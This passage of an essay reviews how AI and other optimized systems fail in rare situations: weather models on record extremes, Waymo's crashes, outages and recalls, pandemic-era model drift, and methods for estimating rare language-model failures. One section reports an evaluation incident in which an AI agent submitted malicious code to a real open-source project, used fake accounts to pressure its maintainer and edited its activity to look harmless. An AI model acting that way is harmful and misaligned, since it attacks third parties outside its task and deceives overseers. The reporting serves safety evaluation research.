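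In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object mainly that the models being compared produce different kinds of forecast. A deterministic AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible futures, while HRES simulates one of them. They argue that comparing the two confuses a difference in what the forecasts are meant to produce with a difference in quality.

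The example supports only part of this objection. It explains why the AI models forecast so few records, but on record days the random forecast is too low by the same 6.4 degrees on average, and its RMS error is larger. If HRES were just one random possibility based on the same information as the AI models, it should not have beaten them on records. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble for more than 80% of record cases, whereas a randomly chosen member would be above it about half the time. HRES must therefore either forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble in general or contain information that the ensemble average lacks.

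### Too many records, and two versions of the truth

HRES would do better on record days if it tended to forecast extremes too often. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the records that each model forecast for 2022, from one to ten days ahead. Their team includes the lead author of the original study. A false alarm is a record that was forecast but didn't happen.

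| Model | Heat records missed | Share of heat forecasts that were false alarms | Heat records forecast per actual one | Wind records missed | Wind records forecast per actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 0.18 |

HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, which lowers its error on the days when there was one. It forecast about the right number of wind records, so overforecasting cannot explain its advantage for wind.

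The models' ranking depended on the score. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only actual records, but at longer lead times it did considerably worse than all the AI models on a score that includes false alarms. That score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which is a strange choice for a public heat warning, where a miss may lead to deaths. When the researchers separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, they found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least.

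An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities by fitting it to actual outcomes. After this correction, AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the study fitted the correction on the same data it used for the test, so a weather service could not count on the full improvement.

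The comparison also depends on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, the data those models were trained on, but scored HRES against the European Centre's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both. The table gives RMS errors for forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for temperature and meters per second for wind. Every column uses ERA5 to determine which cases count as records.

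| Cases | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against European analysis | GraphCast, against European analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| All wind speeds | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

HRES wins easily on heat records, by 0.87 to 1.42, when each model is scored against its own reference. GraphCast wins when both are scored against ERA5, and HRES wins when both are scored against the European analysis. Zhang and colleagues also found HRES ahead when they scored all models against the European analysis, but HRES would be expected to do best on that reference.

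For wind records, by contrast, HRES has the smaller error against either reference. This result is the strongest part of the original argument, but it depends on how the cases are chosen. When Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at cases where both HRES and a given AI model forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

The dispute so far concerns single forecasts, and the AI models involved are no longer the newest. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the original study, called them an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Probabilistic models avoid the problem of averaging possible outcomes, since an ensemble can include both 36°C and 44°C. But *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports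 that Zhang's team suspected these models would have similar trouble with extrapolation.

Wessel and colleagues tested this for heat by comparing two probabilistic AI models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The test covered all land areas in 2022, with forecasts up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the European ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, since weather services rarely use raw output. The table gives the results for record heat, scored against the European analysis.

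| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member | RMS error of ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | – | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| European ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The AI models beat the raw European ensemble in every region and at every lead time, although GenCast's advantage on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the far south. During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the temperature in London on July 19 was higher than in any member of the European ensemble's forecasts from 36 and 12 hours before. The AI models assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

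The raw physics-based ensemble had a high miss rate because its members were too similar and often too cool. A simple correction largely fixed this, and the corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, so the misses don't reflect a limit of physics-based forecasting. The AI models still had clearly better Brier scores.

These results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the European ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the AI models at some lead times, mostly for nighttime temperatures. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models improved on the European ensemble's Brier score for records by 7% to 19%. About half of the station records were still hotter than every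 member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble.

Most records are broken by a small margin, so a good score on records in general is weak evidence of skill on the extraordinary ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, again for 2022, and raised the threshold step by step beyond the old record, in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of a month's most extreme value. For heat forecasts two days ahead, scored against ERA5, the AI models' advantage grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

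This result is weak evidence against fragility, because only 28 heat cases were that extreme and several may belong to the same heatwave. The improvement also came mostly from fewer false alarms. The European ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, while the AI models ranged from forecasting it less often than it occurred to about two and a half times as often. On the 28 actual cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the European ensemble's.

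The evidence for cold is better because there are 203 cases at the same distance. All four AI models did better than the European ensemble on those cases, and WeatherNext 2 roughly halved its error beyond the threshold. For wind, one AI model stayed ahead of the ensemble at every lead time and every margin up to two standard deviations. Two fell behind on the most extreme winds in longer-range forecasts, and a small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

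### Better tracks, weak winds

Tropical cyclones show that a model can improve on one aspect of an extreme event and still get another wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 hurricane-strength cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. In about 90% of the cases scored for the 2025 storms, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the European ensemble did, and GenCast did so in 78%. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. FGN and GenCast both had a larger advantage in overall accuracy near cyclones than worldwide.

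GenCast and FGN still generally underestimated peak winds relative to the European analysis, while the European ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The spread of the AI ensembles was also unreliable.

The study has limitations that don't favor either side. It includes only storms known to have formed, so it cannot detect whether a model predicts cyclones that never form. Its position scores exclude 31 of the 178 storms because too few ensemble members contained a recognizable cyclone. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles it was compared with.

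Squared error cannot fully explain the weak winds, because GenCast and FGN learn to produce a range of possible outcomes. Their storms resemble those in ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, even though developers later fine-tuned both models on the European analysis. The models may have learned from ERA5 to forecast cyclones that are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that this earlier training still affects the models, but they have not shown that it causes the weak winds.

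### Optimization or the objective

Probabilistic models are also heavily trained on past weather, yet they forecast many heat records well, which is evidence against blaming optimization itself. Rewarding a model for giving extremes the right probability seems to remove much of the muting that squared error produces. But the probabilistic models are also newer, and some were trained on more recent data, so the improvement may not come entirely from the objective. The cyclone results point to the training data as a separate source of weakness, and the experiment that removed strong storms does so more directly.

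None of these studies tests the causal claim. They compare AI models with physics-based ones, or AI models that differ in data and objectives, but never copies of one model saved at different points in its training. They also don't examine the statistical distribution of the largest errors, so they leave the tail claim open.

AI weather models have hardly been tested on events far outside the record. In the 2022 data, only four heat cases in ERA5 exceeded the old record by more than 2.5 standard deviations, and none by more than three. These were only local records, so a global model's training data may include similar heat elsewhere. Most large comparisons also leave out extreme rain.

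Researchers could fill the gap with artificial events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm turned toward the US East Coast in a weather model. The resulting storm followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, but its minimum pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms could serve as test cases, but there are no observations to check the forecasts against. Researchers would have to compare them with a physics-based model, whose accuracy that far beyond the record is also uncertain.

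## Failures in the real world: self-driving cars, pandemic-era models and software agents

Experiments cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, and failures in everyday use reveal others. But these failures are a poor guide to how often a system fails, because there is usually no comparison group and no record of the times the system handled the same situation well. People also notice and remember striking failures. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, people filmed driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street but had little reason to film the ones that kept driving.

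Self-driving cars provide the best real-world cases because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

### Waymo's crash record

The most useful independent figures are in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The raw crash reports can't be compared directly with human ones because companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% qualified, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver.

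Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% through chance alone. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

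Newer figures cover more driving but come from Waymo itself. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same claim as a percentage. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo also publishes a running count of serious injuries, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes an earlier peer-reviewed study.

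| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Peer-reviewed study, summarized by eWeek | 56 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections |
| Waymo, through March 2026 | 221 million | 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

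The 94% figure corresponds to 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies that the cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50. That is a large difference, but three crashes are too few to show which situations are dangerous for the cars.

All these rates are averages over the conditions the cars met, which were mostly ordinary traffic. They are good evidence that the system does well on expected shocks. Whether it is fragile to rare ones is harder to check, because many of Waymo's failures in unusual situations involved no collision. A car that blocks a junction or drives into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't raise the crash rate.

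### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Fortune (2025), and Waymo cars stopped mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for remote confirmation that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, which made the congestion worse.

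Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. An invented example shows how the same arrangement can cope with a small outage but fail in a large one. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote helpers, who can together answer 600 requests an hour. Each car normally requests help once every five hours, for a total of 200 requests an hour. Where traffic signals are out, a car requests help after every 15 minutes of driving. If an outage affects 50 cars, the total rises to about 390 requests an hour, and the helpers keep up. If it affects 300, the cars would need more than 1,300 answers an hour. The typical wait then settles at more than 20 minutes, and the affected cars spend over half their time standing still.

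According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Remote help that treats each car separately is badly suited to this.

Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross more decisively at junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. Fewer requests should prevent a similar backlog. The change presumably removes a check from some crossings, so Waymo accepts slightly more risk at each junction to reduce the risk of blocking the city.

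This is only partly a failure of a neural network, since the cars could generally handle a dark signal. Waymo ran out of remote help, a shared resource that was sufficient for ordinary demand. That resembles the limited budget in the PLR model, but Waymo doesn't say how it decided how much help to provide, so the resemblance isn't evidence that optimization caused the shortage. Waymo also doesn't report how much its cars added to the delays. It blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage, and police had to direct human drivers at some junctions too.

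### Closed lanes and police officers

A company recalls self-driving cars by notifying the regulator of a safety defect and then changing the software or restricting where the cars may go, often without taking them to a garage. In December 2025, Waymo issued such a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every recalled car had the same fault, a failure to recognize freeway construction zones and ramp closures.

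The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one case, three cars drove into an active construction zone. A day later, another tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. There were no injuries or collisions. California still banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

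Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed lanes, and the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, which protects people but does not fix the underlying weakness. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled to them by hand. Waymo was still working on a fix for that problem at the end of November.

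Rivers says people manage both tasks fairly reliably. If so, the failures aren't explained by the difficulty of these situations, and they fit the profile claim. But there is no count of how many closed lanes and police officers the cars handled correctly, or how often human drivers made the same mistakes. Freeway construction is also common on real roads, and there is no public information on whether it was rare in the cars' training data.

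### Why copies fail together

If a human driver misreads a construction zone, the next driver may well read it correctly. Three cars with the same software are more likely to make the same mistake. To see what this does to a fleet, suppose each of n cars has a probability p of getting stuck in an outage. The average number of stuck cars is np, however the cars' failures are related. The variance of that number is

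n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The table uses 1,000 cars and a probability of 1%.

| Correlation | Average number stuck | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

If the cars' failures have a correlation of 1, all 1,000 cars get stuck in one outage out of 100, and none get stuck in the other 99. The average is still ten stranded cars per outage, the same as for independent cars, so the failure rate per car or per mile can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A city can work around ten stranded cars much more easily than around 1,000.

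Shared software is only one reason self-driving cars can fail together. In San Francisco, the cars also faced the same outage, drove on the same streets and waited in the same queue for help. Human drivers, who faced the same outage and streets, also got stuck in gridlock.

Correlation between cars' failures makes very large failures more likely, so it is relevant to the tail claim. But showing that the tail is heavy would require the sizes of many incidents, and the fleet's size limits how many cars can fail at once. The mechanism also differs from HOT's, because identical cars would fail together even if they were poorly optimized. Shared software also lets a company that finds the right correction send it to every car, whereas human drivers have to learn separately.

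### Models trained before the pandemic

The 2020 pandemic was a rare shock that affected many systems at once. Models from unrelated developers had all learned from years when people commuted, shopped and visited hospitals as usual, so using a variety of software offered little protection.

The damage was sometimes small. In *Using Explainable Machine Learning to Characterise Data Drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on data from before the pandemic to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. They measured the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.856 on patients from before the pandemic and 0.826 on patients during it.

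Electricity forecasts became less accurate more obviously, because lockdowns closed offices and factories overnight. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, found that models trained on past consumption performed poorly once the lockdown began. Letting the models adjust continually to the latest data reduced the errors considerably, as did using data from Italy, which had locked down earlier. Examples of strong storms from another place had helped in the weather experiments too.

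The French forecasting models add up the separate effects of variables such as temperature and time of day. Even though they weren't deep neural networks, they failed when the relationship between those variables and demand changed. This is consistent with HOT's dependence on the design distribution. It doesn't support the causal claim, because neither study tests whether a less optimized model would have performed better.

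### A software agent attacks a real project

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and work through many steps without supervision. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, ten of which included a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

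In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went outside the task's scope in runs where they had the instructions to solve it properly.

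Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so the behavior was not especially rare in this test. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. During the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. The researchers therefore edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually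 answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They also built 100 new simulated challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

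| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

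GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked difficult. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or the newer models' suspicion of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results cannot separate the two explanations. The size of the improvement also depends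 on the test. In Anthropic's simulations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1, a much smaller drop than AISI found.

### Rare shock or missed tendency

Mythos 5 failed this way in 60% of AISI's varied challenges, so the failure is a tendency of the model rather than the result of one odd prompt. Earlier tests had given little warning of it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which later failed in 8% of AISI's challenges. Part of that gap may be artificial, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its work before a run ended.

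There is also evidence that such incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which the company's models had reached real systems. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others of similar or greater severity. (It did not cover AISI's test.) But most of these transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models seldom had a chance to attack a real target, and the search doesn't establish that they would seldom attack when they had one.

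The failure is best described as a general tendency that appears in an uncommon situation, when an agent has a long, difficult task, open internet access and few safeguards. It supports the claim that optimized systems are robust to expected shocks but fragile to rare ones if such situations were rare in training. Outsiders can't check whether they were, and they may even have been common. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored finishing tasks, though they call their evidence indirect. If they are right, the failure resembles optimizing a flawed reward more than neglecting a rare case.

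Comparing models gives little support to the claim that heavy optimization causes fragility. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell in Anthropic's later models. These models differ in much more than how heavily their developers optimized them.

### Human operators

People fail in rare situations too, and automation can leave them out of practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Both the people and the automation failed, so comparing an AI system with an ideal human operator who is always alert would be misleading.

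Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, cites this accident in a warning about AI agents that repair computer systems. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to fix many ordinary problems, but he foresees them misjudging a complex new problem and making it worse before a person steps in. That person would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done to it. He adds that agents pursue goals in ways that colleagues would find unreasonable, which makes their behavior harder to anticipate. Hochstein thus predicts that agents will be robust to ordinary problems but fragile to unfamiliar ones, though he has no failure rates to support this.

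Self-driving cars do better than human drivers on average. We don't know whether they also do better at dark junctions or in closed lanes, and even 271 million miles contain few examples of any one rare event. People have the advantage of differing from one another. In the AISI incident, the maintainer rejected the agent's code even though several fake accounts supported it, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment.

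## What this implies for safety testing

A long run of clean tests rules out less than one might expect. If a system fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 0.03%, which would allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million probability per query, which will occur once a day on average at a million queries a day. Ruling out a higher rate than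 that with 95% confidence would take about three million clean tests.

Driving is the classic case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to prove that they do no worse than American drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles at the time. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if it was about the same as the human rate, because a measurement that precise needs nearly 100 fatalities. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost reach the first figure, but they would prove the point only if nobody had died and the system had stayed the same throughout, and Waymo has changed its software many times.

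The bound also assumes that the tests have the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the tests leave out. The system could fail on every one of them, 10 million times in a billion uses, and still pass all 10,000 tests.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts of misbehavior rates before looking at the rates in actual use.

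Most of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they can fix, and much less to changes in what users ask.

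Overall, replaying conversations forecast the rates no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and developers most need a forecast when rates change that much.

Replays are random samples, so the 3/n bound applies to them too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

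### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether a model failed discards useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may comply once in 100,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

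Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when a model answers many more queries than developers can test. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set.
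2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this straight line for many distributions, but not all.

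An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability then shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when queries become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

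Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test set sizes. Overestimating the risk is generally safer here than underestimating it, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

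The method has several weak points. With only ten queries, luck in choosing the test set affects the result. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests, while real ones can involve billions of queries. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but attackers who adapt to a model will send different ones.

HOT suggests another reason for caution. The line is reliable only if the very worst cases continue the trend seen among the nearly worst. A backdoor that responds only to one trigger would violate this condition, because queries without the trigger don't reveal the backdoor. So would any other flaw separate from the model's ordinary weaknesses, like a single misplaced tree in a firebreak.

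### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another approach is to make the rare event common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that all of a system's failures occur on a kind of input that makes up one in a million real cases. A tester draws half of 1,000 tests from that kind, which makes it 500,000 times as common as in real use, and therefore counts each failure as only 1/500,000 of a failure. If 100 tests fail, the estimated failure rate is

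(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 500,000) = 2 × 10^(−7)

or one in five million. Random testing would need many millions of tests to find this.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a language model will produce a particular token as its next output, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models, with one to four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

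Importance sampling did best, but it requires finding inputs that trigger the output, and sometimes nobody can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

They therefore also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method beat random sampling but not importance sampling. It assumes the two parts are independent, and they may not be.

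These experiments are very different from the failures that worry developers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. The output was a single token, which a developer could simply block, whereas a harmful plan spans thousands of tokens.

In work published in 2026, Angell and colleagues moved closer to realistic cases by estimating the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a request's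 wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior from a model's answers alone. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the ones with the worst answers, make variations of those, and repeat the process with a higher threshold for how bad an answer must be. If a tenth of the prompts meet the threshold at each of three stages, the overall probability is one in a thousand. With as few as 200 answers, the method estimated how often models, including the frontier models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long output. But the prompts are artificial sequences of tokens, and the results changed considerably with how the researchers generated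 them. The researchers warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

The best estimator also depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited Wu and Hilton's setting and found that importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest outputs. They applied the same step-by-step narrowing as Eshra and colleagues to a model's internal activity. This was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method in two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate, so a team checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

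### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for the worst input they can find, without estimating how likely it is. This is how Wang and colleagues discovered a weakness in KataGo that years of superhuman play had not revealed. A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it will happen, and Jones and colleagues note that a search may turn up inputs too rare to matter in practice.

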